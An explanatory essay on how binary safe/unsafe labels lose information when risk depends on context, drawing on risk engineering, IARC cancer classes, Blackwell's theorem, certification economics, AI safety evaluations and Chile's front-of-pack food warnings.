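# The costs of binary safety labels for risks that depend on context

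## What is a binary safety label, and what makes a risk contextual?

A binary safety label puts a product, text, model or tool into one of two classes, such as safe and unsafe, pass and fail, or warning and no warning. For example, an electrician tests an office kettle and sticks a "passed" tag on it. A filter marks a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe before the user sees it. A company announces that its new AI model has passed its safety tests. An online store puts a "verified" badge on a browser add-on. Every add-on without the badge then falls into the other class, whether or not anyone has checked it.

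Binary safety labels are quick to read and easy to act on. But many risks are contextual, meaning that their size depends on the user, the task, the setting or, for AI, the system's abilities. A kettle that passed its safety test has the same tag wherever it is used, but it is much more dangerous where a toddler can pull the cord than on an office counter.

### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

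Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure (contact with the hazard), the chance that something goes wrong, and the chance that people can avoid or limit the damage when it does. Bleach is the same hazard with the same worst outcome whether it is on a high shelf or a nursery floor, but the risk is greater on the floor because a child can reach it there.

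Assessors often turn this into a product, R = S × L, with S for severity and L for likelihood. The formula is less objective than it looks, because someone has to choose the event whose likelihood goes into it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows how much the result depends on that choice. Suppose one in a million conversations with a chatbot does harm. The probability of harm in a single conversation is 0.000001. If people hold ten million conversations in a year, the probability that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, which is above 99.99%. An assessor could correctly call the same chatbot low-risk based on the first probability and high-risk based on the second.

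An older scheme by Kaplan and Garrick, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI, guards against this by starting with a scenario of what can happen, which brings in the context, and then considering how likely it is and what would follow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI tend to use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In the engineers' terms, a language model's tendency to produce biased text is a hazard, and it becomes a risk of a particular size only once an assessor has assigned a severity and a likelihood to the harm.

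The word "safe" is relative too. An ISO/IEC guide for standard-writers defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Because the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, the guide advises dropping the adjective where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) applies this definition to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and asks who must find the risk unacceptable.

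### The cancer agency's classes

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), sorts foods, chemicals, occupations and other exposures into groups. Group 1, the top class, means "carcinogenic to humans". It includes tobacco smoking and asbestos, and IARC added processed meat in 2015 because of evidence that eating it causes colorectal cancer.

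Ham is not as dangerous as cigarettes. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers on the decision, explains that the classes describe how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not the level of risk. It cites estimates from the Global Burden of Disease Project, an academic research group, that diets high in processed meat account for about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide. Air pollution accounts for more than 200,000, alcohol for 600,000 and tobacco for about 1 million, nearly thirty times the figure for processed meat. These estimates are old, but IARC's *Global and regional cancer burden attributable to modifiable risk factors* (2026) does not replace the comparison. It links 7.1 million of the 18.7 million new cancer cases in 2022 to causes that people can change, but it counts cases instead of deaths and leaves out some parts of diet for lack of data.

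Death tolls reflect both how dangerous an exposure is and how many people have it, so it helps to look at one person's risk too. WHO reports that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If 40 people in 1,000 would get colorectal cancer anyway (a round number for illustration), eating 50 grams a day would raise that to about 47. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to The Nutrition Source's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, a page from Harvard's school of public health. The comparison is rough because the cancers are different, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

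In the rules for its series of monographs, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. It identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be widespread at low levels and because nobody knows the exposure levels in many populations. That seems a sound reason to work this way, since an agency that waited for good exposure data everywhere would warn people very late. The series was less aptly named, since its title included "risk" from 1971 until 2019, when IARC changed "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

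*Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) contains both kinds of statement about aspartame, a sweetener common in diet drinks. IARC classed it as "possibly carcinogenic", the third of its four levels. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives that WHO runs with the UN's food agency, reaffirmed that people can safely consume up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. That limit is 2,800 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed it. By the same arithmetic, a 20-kilogram child would reach the limit at about three or four cans. The two findings don't conflict, because only JECFA's accounts for exposure, which also makes it the only one of much use to someone deciding how much to drink.

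### What the risk of an AI system depends on

AI researchers broadly accept that context matters. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a day of discussion among researchers in the United States, reports a consensus that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, argues that expected risk depends on the probabilities of outcomes, which depend on both the system and its surroundings, so risk is not a property of the model alone. Researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to call a model safe without naming a use. Habli complains that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid naming one.

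Three things mainly make a risk contextual, and the most obvious is the user. The NSF workshop's example is a robot that spills water. Someone can mop up the spill in a laboratory, but the same spill can do much more harm in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Risk can depend on the task even when the scene stays the same. *GuardianBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that act in the physical world, pairs two instructions for a single scene, one hazardous there and the other safe. Three judges who read only the text rated both kinds of instruction as overwhelmingly benign. A label based on the wording alone would miss the danger, because it appears only when the instruction and the scene are considered together.

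Risk also depends on what the system can do. Suppose someone asks two models, in the same words, to find a way into a company's network. The weaker one returns advice from any introductory textbook, while the stronger one returns an attack that works. A label on the request would be the same in both cases, but the uplift would differ. Uplift is how much more a given person can do with the model than with the other means they have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers measure it by comparing how people perform on a task with the AI system and without it, for example with only an internet connection. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, since a professional hacker may learn nothing from an answer that would help a beginner a great deal.

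### Coarse labels and context-blind labels

A safety label is coarse if it has so few values that it puts unlike cases in one class. It is context-blind if it takes the same value for every user and every use. Critics of safety labels tend to conflate these two faults, but a label can have either without the other.

A label can be binary and still take context into account. A toy box either carries the warning "Not for children under three" or does not, but the warning specifies the age group it applies to. A chatbot safety score of 87 out of 100 is much finer, but it is the same whether the user is a parent, a hospital or a bank.

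| | Context-blind: one value for everybody | Conditional: states for whom or for what use |
|---|---|---|
| **Two values** | "Safe" or "unsafe" on a chatbot's answer | "Not for children under three" on a toy |
| **Many values** | A 100-point safety score for a model | A daily limit of 40 mg of aspartame per kg of body weight |

The distinction matters because adding more grades to a label fixes only its coarseness. Suppose a product harms 1 adult in 1,000 and 1 child in 10, and a tenth of its users are children. Among 1,000 users, it will harm about one adult and ten children, an overall rate of 1.1%. That figure is about eleven times too high for adults and nine times too low for children, so it is wrong for every user. Reporting it to three more decimal places would not help, but even a crude warning about children would. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) looks for this kind of gap in AI systems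 by comparing context-blind scores for how appropriate an answer is with the answer's safety for particular user profiles.

Labels can also include context without using more grades. *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* proposes keeping the cancer agency's groups but changing the wording of the entries. Solar radiation in Group 1 would become "excessive solar radiation", and the entry for etoposide, a cancer drug that can itself cause cancer, would carry the note "beneficial under certain conditions". Neither this change nor splitting Group 1 into ten finer grades of evidence would separate ham from cigarettes, because the scale measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk.

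Real scales do not always fit into one cell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company that scores each hazard from 1 to 64, according to its likelihood, its severity and how easily people can detect or control it. This fine-grained scale is context-blind if the company scores a hazard once for all customers, and conditional if it scores the hazard again for each use. The NSF workshop's participants noted that safety can involve several goals that conflict, or that nobody can rank against each other. In that case, a single score has the same limitation whether the scale has two points or 64.

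### Labels and decisions

A person who buys a kettle or releases a model eventually has to decide yes or no, but a yes-or-no label is enough for that decision only when everybody has roughly the same use and the same tolerance for risk. A kettle with a bare live wire should fail for every buyer, and a longer report would help none of them. But a games company and a hospital can read the same evidence about a chatbot and reasonably choose differently, and whoever labels it simply "safe" makes that choice for both of them.

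Regulators often separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, uses "risk assessment" for finding the level of a risk and "risk evaluation" for combining that result with policy considerations to inform a decision. IARC makes no recommendations about regulation, which it leaves to governments. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* describes the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context". A developer or regulator can base a yes-or-no decision on this argument, which can be as long as necessary.

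A binary label usually depends on someone's choice of threshold, the point on the scale at which the label changes. *Schützen* (2026), which tests language models in Bulgarian and German, counts any refusal as safe and checks other answers against a list of criteria. In risk areas with three to eight criteria, an answer may miss between one and four of them and still count as safe. The researchers sensibly set those allowances by comparing them with human judgments, but someone who sees only the word "safe" cannot tell an answer that meets every criterion from one that misses several.

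In *GuardianBench*, by contrast, experts rate the severity and likelihood of each hazardous instruction, and the instruction counts as unsafe if severity times likelihood is at least 9. The researchers discard hazardous instructions that score lower, so that the safe class contains no borderline cases. This is careful work for an experiment, but a shop or a regulator cannot discard borderline products and has to label each one safe or unsafe. If it publishes the severity and likelihood ratings along with the label, a hospital that tolerates less risk can set the threshold at 6 instead of 9. With only the label, the hospital would have to repeat the assessment.

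## What does a two-way label lose, and when does it tell people more?

A hospital wants a stricter threshold than a games company because it has more to lose. Let B be the benefit of using a thing once, L the loss if it does harm, and p the probability that it does. The expected loss is p × L, so using the thing is worthwhile only if B > p × L, or p < B/L. The user's cut-off for p is therefore B/L.

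Suppose each answer from a chatbot saves a games company or a hospital an hour of work. A harmful answer takes the games company 100 hours to put right, but does the hospital as much damage as losing 10,000 hours. The games company should therefore use the chatbot only if fewer than 1% of its answers are harmful, while the hospital's cut-off is 0.01%. If 0.2% of the answers are harmful, the games company should use the chatbot and the hospital should not. No two-way label can be right for both, whatever threshold the labeller chooses, but both could compare the 0.2% figure with their own cut-offs.

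The figure works here because both users face the same probability of harm and differ only in what they could gain or lose. When a risk depends on context, that probability also differs between users.

### Two groups of users

Suppose a product has 100 users who all have B = 1 and L = 100, so everyone's cut-off is 1%. The risk of harm is 0.2% for 90 of them and 5% for the other 10. The average risk is (90 × 0.2% + 10 × 5%) / 100 = 0.68%, which is below 1%, so a labeller who works from the average will call the product safe.

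Each low-risk user who follows the label gains 1 and expects to lose 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. Each high-risk user gains 1 and expects to lose 5, for a net loss of 4. If all 100 use the product, the total is 90 × 0.8 − 10 × 4 = 32. If nobody does, it is 0. If only the low-risk users do, it is 72. The "safe" label is therefore better than an "unsafe" one, but its total is 40 lower than the 72 possible with a separate label for each group.

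If the mix changes to 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk users, the average risk rises to 1.16% and the label changes to "unsafe", although the product and the risk within each group stay the same.

| | 90 low-risk and 10 high-risk users | 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.68% | 1.16% |
| Label, with a threshold of 1% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Total gain if everybody uses the product | 32 | −16 |
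| Total gain if nobody does | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain if only low-risk users do | 72 | 64 |

The label performs worst near the point where it switches between "safe" and "unsafe". When one user in six is high-risk, the average is exactly 1%, and the gains and losses cancel. Either label then gives the same total, while a separate label for each group would be worth about 67. The mix of users also matters in testing. A company that recruits few high-risk people for its trial can get a "safe" label for a product that would have failed with a more representative group, even if no one falsifies a result.

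In these totals, one person's gain can offset another's loss. Someone who objects to that might want the "unsafe" label even in the 90/10 population, since it spares ten people a loss of 4 each while the others lose only 0.8 each. But they would have no reason to prefer that label to one that warns only the ten.

The example makes one assumption that is unfavourable to the two-way label, which is that users know nothing about their own risk. Parents, for instance, usually know that they have a toddler. If some high-risk users realise they are at high risk and ignore the word "safe", the loss from the label is less than 40.

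It also favors the label for each group because it leaves out the testing needed to measure each group's risk. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without any harm, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. One average figure therefore takes about 300 trials, and separate figures for ten groups take about 3,000. The extra trials hardly matter for a cheap automated test, but with human subjects they may determine whether to label each group separately.

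### Blackwell's theorem

The gap between 32 and 72 is an example of a general result by the American statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studied a way of ranking sources of information that the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had introduced. One source is more informative than another if people who have it can do at least as well in every possible decision, whatever they stand to gain or lose. This standard is demanding, since doing worse in even one decision breaks the ranking.

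The theorem connects this ranking with blurring, or "garbling" in the field's own term. To garble a signal is to replace it with a new one while looking at nothing except the original. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the definition as

σ′(d′|s) = Σ κ(d, d′) × σ(d|s), summed over all d.

Here σ(d|s) is the probability of getting signal d when the true state is s, and κ(d, d′) is the probability of replacing d with d′. For a safety label, κ is always 0 or 1. If the pass mark is 70, for example, a score of 73 always becomes "pass" and a score of 64 always becomes "fail".

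The theorem implies that blurring a signal never makes it more valuable to a single decision maker. Someone who has the score can always work out the label from it and do whatever they would have done with the label alone, so they can't do worse with the score and may do better.

The converse of the theorem is also true. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, then the other must be a garbling of it. This direction is much harder to prove, and in 1951 Blackwell proved it only for problems with two possible states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the result to experiments with any number of outcomes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists five equivalent ways to state the theorem, and *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) traces its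 use in current AI research.

Suppose one agency calls products safe if their risk is below 0.5%, and another uses a threshold of 1%. Nobody can work out either agency's label from the other's, so neither label is a garbling of the other, and each must serve some users better. People whose own cut-off is 0.5% want the strict label, and people whose cut-off is 1% want the lenient one. The question of which threshold is correct therefore often has no answer unless someone first says whose decision the label is for.

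A two-way label is never more valuable than the exact figure, but it can be equally valuable. The exact figure adds nothing when everyone faces the same risk and the label's threshold matches a cut-off they all share. A kettle with a bare live wire is roughly such a case.

The theorem covers only a person who decides alone, reads the signal without effort and uses a signal that already exists. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states it for problems with a single player and treats games separately, because in a game other people may react to what a player knows. For example, a poker player with a strong hand does worse if the whole table can see it. Producers may likewise react to how much a label will reveal about them, and the best defence of two-way labels starts from that possibility.

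### The cost of splitting a measure in two

Researchers in psychology and medicine often divide people into "high" and "low" groups on a measure such as anxiety or blood pressure before they look for a relationship with something else. Because of this, they have closely studied how much information such a split destroys.

*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives a formula for the effect of splitting a normally distributed (bell-curve) measure into two groups. The split multiplies the measure's correlation with any other normally distributed measure by h/√(pq), where p and q are the shares of people above and below the split and h is the height of the curve at that point. At the median, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation falls to 0.798 of its original value. The share of variation that the measure explains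 falls to 0.798 squared, or 0.637, of its original value.

For example, splitting the predictor at its median reduces a correlation of 0.40 to 0.32. With 50 people, a standard test would have an 84% chance of detecting the original correlation and a 63% chance of detecting the reduced one. Without the split, 32 people would be enough for the same 63% chance, so the split wastes about 36% of the sample. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, put the waste at a third of the data. If the researcher also splits the outcome at its median, the correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.26.

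Safety thresholds are rarely at the median, and the formula gives a much larger loss for thresholds far from it. If a label marks the worst 10% of products as unsafe, the correlation shrinks to about 0.58 of its original value. If it marks the worst 1%, the correlation shrinks to about 0.27. Someone who later uses such labels to learn what makes products dangerous has lost most of the evidence, because a product that barely passed and a very safe one have the same label.

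A split distorts the cases near the threshold most. Altman and Royston point out that it makes people just above and just below the threshold look very different when they are very similar. It also makes people at opposite ends of the same class look identical. Splitting hides curved relationships too. If harm is rare at low and high doses of something but common in the middle, a comparison of "low" and "high" may show no difference.

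Splitting scores into two groups can create an effect that isn't there. MacCallum and colleagues built 100 cases in which an outcome depended on only one of two correlated measures. An analysis of the full scores correctly gave the irrelevant measure a weight of zero. After they split both measures at the median, the irrelevant one had a statistically significant effect. This happens because "high" on the relevant measure includes both moderately high and very high scores, and the correlated measure helps distinguish them. A safety analyst who knows only whether users are children or adults, and novices or experienced, could likewise conclude that experience matters when only age does.

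Researchers still often split continuous variables into two groups. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* reports 1,350 Google Scholar results since 2020 for "median split" together with "obesity". One excuse for splitting is that it sometimes gives a stronger result. MacCallum and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 random samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.10. Splitting raised the correlation in 4,126 of the samples by chance.

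Labels can still be useful for decisions. Altman and Royston accept that doctors find it helpful to call a patient "hypertensive", and the medical guidance *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* says that decisions require categories but statistical analysis does not. A correlation measures how well a label tracks the whole scale, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug may care about only one point on it. It is therefore sensible to keep the measurements and derive the label from them, so that doctors can use the label and researchers can still use the numbers.

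When two classes are too few, a few more recover most of the loss. Altman and Royston note that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. For example, if a quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best guess with no label is 0.5, and the mean squared error is 1/12. Splitting the scale into k equal classes divides that error by k², so two classes remove 75% of it, four remove about 94% and five remove 96%. Going from five classes to a hundred can remove at most another 4% of the original error.

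### When pass/fail informs the public better

All these calculations concern a product that has already been measured, so the only question is how much of the result to publish. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) consider what happens when producers can refuse to be measured. Their argument is the strongest defence of two-way labels because it doesn't rely on readers being lazy, and the certifier in their model wants only to inform the public as well as possible.

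In the model, a product has a quality q, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which its producer knows and buyers don't. The certifier can measure q exactly, but only if the producer applies, which takes time and trouble, measured by c. Buyers value a certified product at the quality they infer from its grade, and an uncertified one at the average quality of all uncertified products. A producer applies if the certificate raises buyers' estimate by more than c. The certifier tries to minimise the mean squared error of buyers' estimates.

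Suppose c is 0.4 and the certifier publishes exact grades. A producer of quality x that is indifferent between applying and staying out would get x − 0.4 by applying and x/2 by staying out, since x/2 is the average quality of the producers below x. These are equal at x = 0.8, so only the top fifth of producers apply, and buyers learn only that the rest are below 0.8. The expected error is 2c³/3, or about 0.043.

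Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether quality is above 0.5. Buyers value a pass at 0.75 and no certificate at 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost of 0.4, so every producer above 0.5 applies. A producer with a quality of 0.6 would not have applied for exact grading, at a cost of 0.4 for a grade of 0.6. It applies for a pass because buyers then value its product at 0.75, the same as better products. Buyers know less about the top fifth than under exact grading but more about everyone else, and the expected error falls to 1/48, or about 0.021.

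A mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, reduces the error further, to c³/6, or 0.011. The certifier gives a plain pass to products between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above 0.8.

| Scheme | Who applies at c = 0.4 | Error at c = 0.4 | Who applies at c = 0.2 | Error at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | Above 0.8 | 0.043 | Above 0.4 | 0.005 |
| Pass/fail, threshold 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
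| Pass plus exact top scores | Above 0.4 | 0.011 | Above 0.2 | 0.001 |

At c = 0.2 the ranking of exact grades and pass/fail reverses. Exact grading now attracts the top 60% of producers, and its error is about a quarter of pass/fail's. The two schemes tie at a high cost, about 0.31, which is nearly a third of the difference in value between the worst possible product and the best. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite evidence that certification can be expensive and slow, including an average wait of 4.3 months for an eco-label, but this evidence does not establish how often certification costs that much. At lower costs, even the model's own assumptions do not support bare pass/fail in this example.

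Their general results are a little more favourable to coarse labels. They prove that when certification is voluntary and costly, the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honors, never purely exact grading. Pass/fail can be best when most products are poor and the cost is high. When most products are good, exact grading can fail to attract any applicants. In one of their examples, nobody applies for exact grades once the cost reaches a third, while pass/fail can still attract applicants at costs of up to two thirds.

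The theory predicts that voluntary labels will be coarse and compulsory ones fine, since a government that can force producers to take part doesn't need to attract them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen tested this on a database of environmental labels. Among 174 voluntary labels from OECD countries, only 5 had exact grades or more than a few levels. All 5 compulsory labels were fine or exact. For instance, the voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances shows only that the product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost.

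The comparison includes only five compulsory labels, and governments may have required labels mainly where quality was easy to express as a number. Product review sites provide another test, because they don't need a camera maker's permission to review its camera. Most of them publish numerical scores, as the theory predicts.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model does not contradict Blackwell's theorem. The theorem compares two signals about the same products, but in the model the choice of label changes which products the certifier gets to measure. If every product has already been tested, publishing less of the result can only lose information.

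### Attention, incentives and cheap rules

A more familiar defence of two-way labels is that people have little time to read longer ones. The worked example shows when this argument holds. In the 90/10 population, a user who does not know which group she is in expects to gain 0.32 by following the word "safe". If she learns her group from the longer label, she can expect to gain 0.72, which is 0.40 more. She is right to stop at "safe" if the effort of reading and understanding the longer label outweighs that extra 0.40.

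Intuition about how much effort a longer label takes can mislead, so the question needs experiments. In 2005, Congress directed the US Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the exact figures on the EnergyGuide label with a simple star ranking. Harbaugh and Rasmusen report that the commission reviewed the evidence, ran its own tests, and found that consumers learned most from exact energy costs. But dollars a year may be unusually easy to use, and people may find a 0.2% risk of injury harder. A label can also include both a word and a figure, so that people in a hurry can read just the word.

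Two-way labels may also push producers to improve. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) shows why a minimum standard can raise quality more than exact grades, even though exact grades reward every small improvement. Suppose that reaching quality q costs a producer q², and that buyers pay q for a quality they can see. With exact grades, the producer chooses q = 0.5, which gives the highest profit, q − q² = 0.25. Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether quality reaches 0.9. Buyers assume that a product that fails has zero quality and pay nothing for it, so a producer that falls short cannot make a profit. The producer therefore raises its quality from 0.5 to 0.9, where it earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09.

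The same standard can make a weaker producer give up. If reaching quality q costs 2q², the producer would choose 0.25 with exact grades, but reaching the standard of 0.9 would cost 1.62, so it would invest nothing. Whether the standard raises average quality depends on how many producers improve to meet it and how many give up. Xiao finds that when abilities cluster towards the top, pass/fail gives the highest expected quality of any rating that involves no randomness. When they cluster around the middle, it is better to set a minimum standard and publish exact scores above it.

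This argument is about improving products, and a scheme that improves them may not help buyers choose among them. In Xiao's model it does both, because producers that pass meet the standard exactly, so buyers can infer their quality. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, study a case where a pass is harder to interpret. They ask whether a test should measure results, as Energy Star does, or effort and procedures, as the ISO 9001 quality standard does. Talented producers can pass a test of results alone with little effort. A test of procedures alone guarantees nothing about the product, so buyers may expect little from a pass, and producers then have no reason to invest.

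In their model, the best pass/fail test passes a producer that either reaches a high bar for results or reaches a lower bar and also proves it made enough effort. This may motivate producers very well, but a buyer who sees only "passed" cannot tell which bar the product met.

Another defence comes from law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers set in advance, with standards, whose content a court or official works out afterwards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to gather the information beforehand. But standards usually take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and the court has to decide it. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

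Rules tend to be cheaper than case-by-case investigation when the same question comes up often. Suppose an agency spends $1 million developing a safety label, and the label saves each user $50 compared with investigating the product alone. The label pays for itself after 20,000 users. If the product has only three industrial customers, letting each of them investigate is cheaper.

This is a good argument for settling things in advance, but a weaker one for settling them with two values. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats a rule's level of detail and the timing of when its content is set as separate matters. A table of doses by age and body weight is as much a rule as "safe" is. Simple rules are easier to write and apply, but they catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. In the 80/20 population, a ban based on the "unsafe" label would prevent 80 people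 from gaining 0.8 each. Whether a more detailed rule is worth the extra effort depends on the size of such errors, which can be large for contextual risks.

### One quality for every buyer

Harbaugh and Rasmusen give each product a single quality that is the same for every buyer. This assumption fits energy labels fairly well, since a fridge that uses little electricity in one kitchen will probably use little in another. It does not fit risks that depend on context. They extend the model to buyers who know in advance that some producers tend to be better than others, and find that several letter grades can then be best. But even in that extension, a product is equally good for everyone who buys it.

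To see roughly what happens if that changes, suppose that in their example with c = 0.4, each product is 0.2 better than its average for half of its buyers and 0.2 worse for the other half, and that buyers can't tell which half they are in. A label based on the average doesn't reduce this variation, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error of every scheme. The error is now 0.083 for exact grades, 0.061 for pass/fail and 0.051 for honors. The ranking is the same, but even with the best scheme, almost four fifths of the error comes from differences between buyers.

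Mean squared error is also an odd measure of success for a safety label, because it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. In the worked example, a high-risk user loses 4 from a wrong "safe" label, while a low-risk user loses only 0.8 from a wrong "unsafe" one. The measure also ignores people's cut-offs. At c = 0.4, pass/fail has half the error of exact grading, but a hospital that needs a quality of at least 0.9 is better off with exact grades. Under pass/fail, it knows only that passing products average 0.75, so it can't safely buy any of them, whereas exact grades let it pick out the products above 0.9, because all of those producers applied. A buyer who needs only 0.5 is better off with pass/fail. Which scheme "informs the public better" therefore depends on the quality each buyer needs.

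Honors grading largely avoids this conflict. At the same cost, it gives exact scores to every product that exact grading would have covered, and it divides the rest into passed and uncertified. Buyers lose nothing compared with exact grading, whatever their cut-off. If a voluntary scheme has to be coarse, honors grading seems a better model than a bare pass.

The part of the reply that does apply to contextual risks is a problem for critics of two-way labels, because labels that distinguish between users may also drive producers away. Suppose a chatbot has a quality of 0.8 for adults and 0.3 for children, and there are equal numbers of each. Its average quality is 0.55, so it would pass a single test with a threshold of 0.5, and buyers would value it at 0.75. If the certificate had to show separate results for adults and children, adults would value the chatbot at 0.75 and parents at 0.25,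 an average of 0.5. The company would have 0.1 left after paying the certification cost of 0.4, but would get 0.25 by staying out. It therefore wouldn't apply, and adults would lose a useful label too.

A certifier could respond by letting companies apply for one use at a time. If the adult test costs 0.2, the company applies, because it gains 0.25 on average from passing, and the label reads "passed for adults". The label is still two-way, but a parent can see that it doesn't cover children. If the adult test alone costs as much as the combined one, the company again doesn't apply, so the fees matter as much as the wording. A regulator that can require both tests avoids this problem, as does a reviewer who can buy the chatbot and test it without asking the company.

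## What have warning labels on food changed?

The sugar content of a box of cereal, unlike the safety of a chatbot, is the same for every customer. Nutrition warnings are therefore a favourable test of binary labels, and economists have studied Chile's unusually closely.

### Chile's warnings

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warnings on the front of packaged foods nationwide. There are limits for sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat, and a product must have a separate "High in" warning for each limit it exceeds. Legislators based the limits on the 90th percentile for unprocessed foods and tightened them in two further stages, announced from the start.

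| Limit from | Sugar in solids (per 100 g) | Calories in solids (per 100 g) | Sugar in liquids (per 100 ml) | Calories in liquids (per 100 ml) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 22.5 g | 350 kcal | 6 g | 100 kcal |
| June 2018 | 15 g | 300 kcal | 5 g | 80 kcal |
| June 2019 | 10 g | 275 kcal | 5 g | 70 kcal |

Foods with no added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup are exempt, so plain oats have no calorie warning even though they exceed 350 kcal. The law also banned selling products with warnings in schools and advertising them to children under 14. These bans may have caused some of the changes after 2016.

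### Cereals that shoppers had misjudged

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, followed 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, the largest food retailer in Chile, from May 2015 to March 2018. They focused on breakfast cereal, where about 60% of products received at least one warning under the first limits.

They also wanted to know what shoppers had believed before the warnings appeared. It was too late to ask Chileans, so in 2019 they surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels yet. The respondents estimated the sugar and calories in each cereal. Their sugar estimates were fairly good, with a correlation of 0.76 with the true figures, but for calories the correlation was only 0.26.

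After the law took effect, sales of cereals with warnings fell by 26% relative to sales of those without. Among the cereals with warnings, sales of those that people had thought were low in calories fell by about 40%, and the loss lasted to the end of the data. Those that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first, but the effect faded within six months.

The 40% figure measures the fall in sales of cereals with warnings relative to those without, so it overstates the fall in absolute sales. When a shopper swaps a cereal with a warning for one without, the first loses a sale and the second gains one, so the gap between them grows by two sales. The figure also depends on Argentines being a good stand-in for Chileans, although the researchers use only the ranking of the cereals and the distances between them, which were more consistent across versions of the survey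 than the estimates themselves.

The pattern is consistent with shoppers using the warning to correct their estimates. Suppose a shopper thinks a cereal has about 340 kcal per 100 grams, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16, which is typical of the survey. A "High in calories" warning rules out everything below 350, so her best estimate rises to about 360. If she had started at 380, the warning would have ruled out very little and raised her estimate by only about 1, so she would have had much less reason to put the box back.

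### Just under the limit

Producers had a strong reason to get a cereal under a limit but little reason to go further. Of the cereals covered by the law, 27 were above the sugar limit of 22.5 grams in 2016. By 2018 producers had brought nine of them below it, six to between 20 and 22.5 grams. They also brought 13 of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit of 350 within it, eight of them to right at 350.

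Although producers did the minimum, the average cereal improved. Sugar content, weighted by sales before the law, fell from 21.5 to 19.1 grams per 100 grams, or 11.5%, and calories fell by 2.8%. Many producers replaced sugar with sweeteners such as maltitol, sucralose and stevia. The study's estimate of the benefit assumes these sweeteners are harmless and is too high if they are not.

To value these effects, Barahona and colleagues built a model in which a box of cereal is worth its taste minus its price and the long-term harm from its sugar and calories. Shoppers choose based on the amounts of sugar and calories they expect, but the harm depends on the actual amounts. Mistaken beliefs therefore lead people to buy cereal they would not have bought had they known the actual amounts, and a label adds value by preventing some of these purchases.

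If producers had not reacted, the warnings would have been worth $0.27 a year to the average customer, who spent about $25 a year on cereal. If producers change only their prices, the gain falls to $0.25, because cereals without warnings become more expensive. If they also change their recipes, it rises to $0.46, or 1.8% of spending. Recipe changes therefore account for a large part of the benefit, which supports the argument that pass/fail labels can push producers to improve their products.

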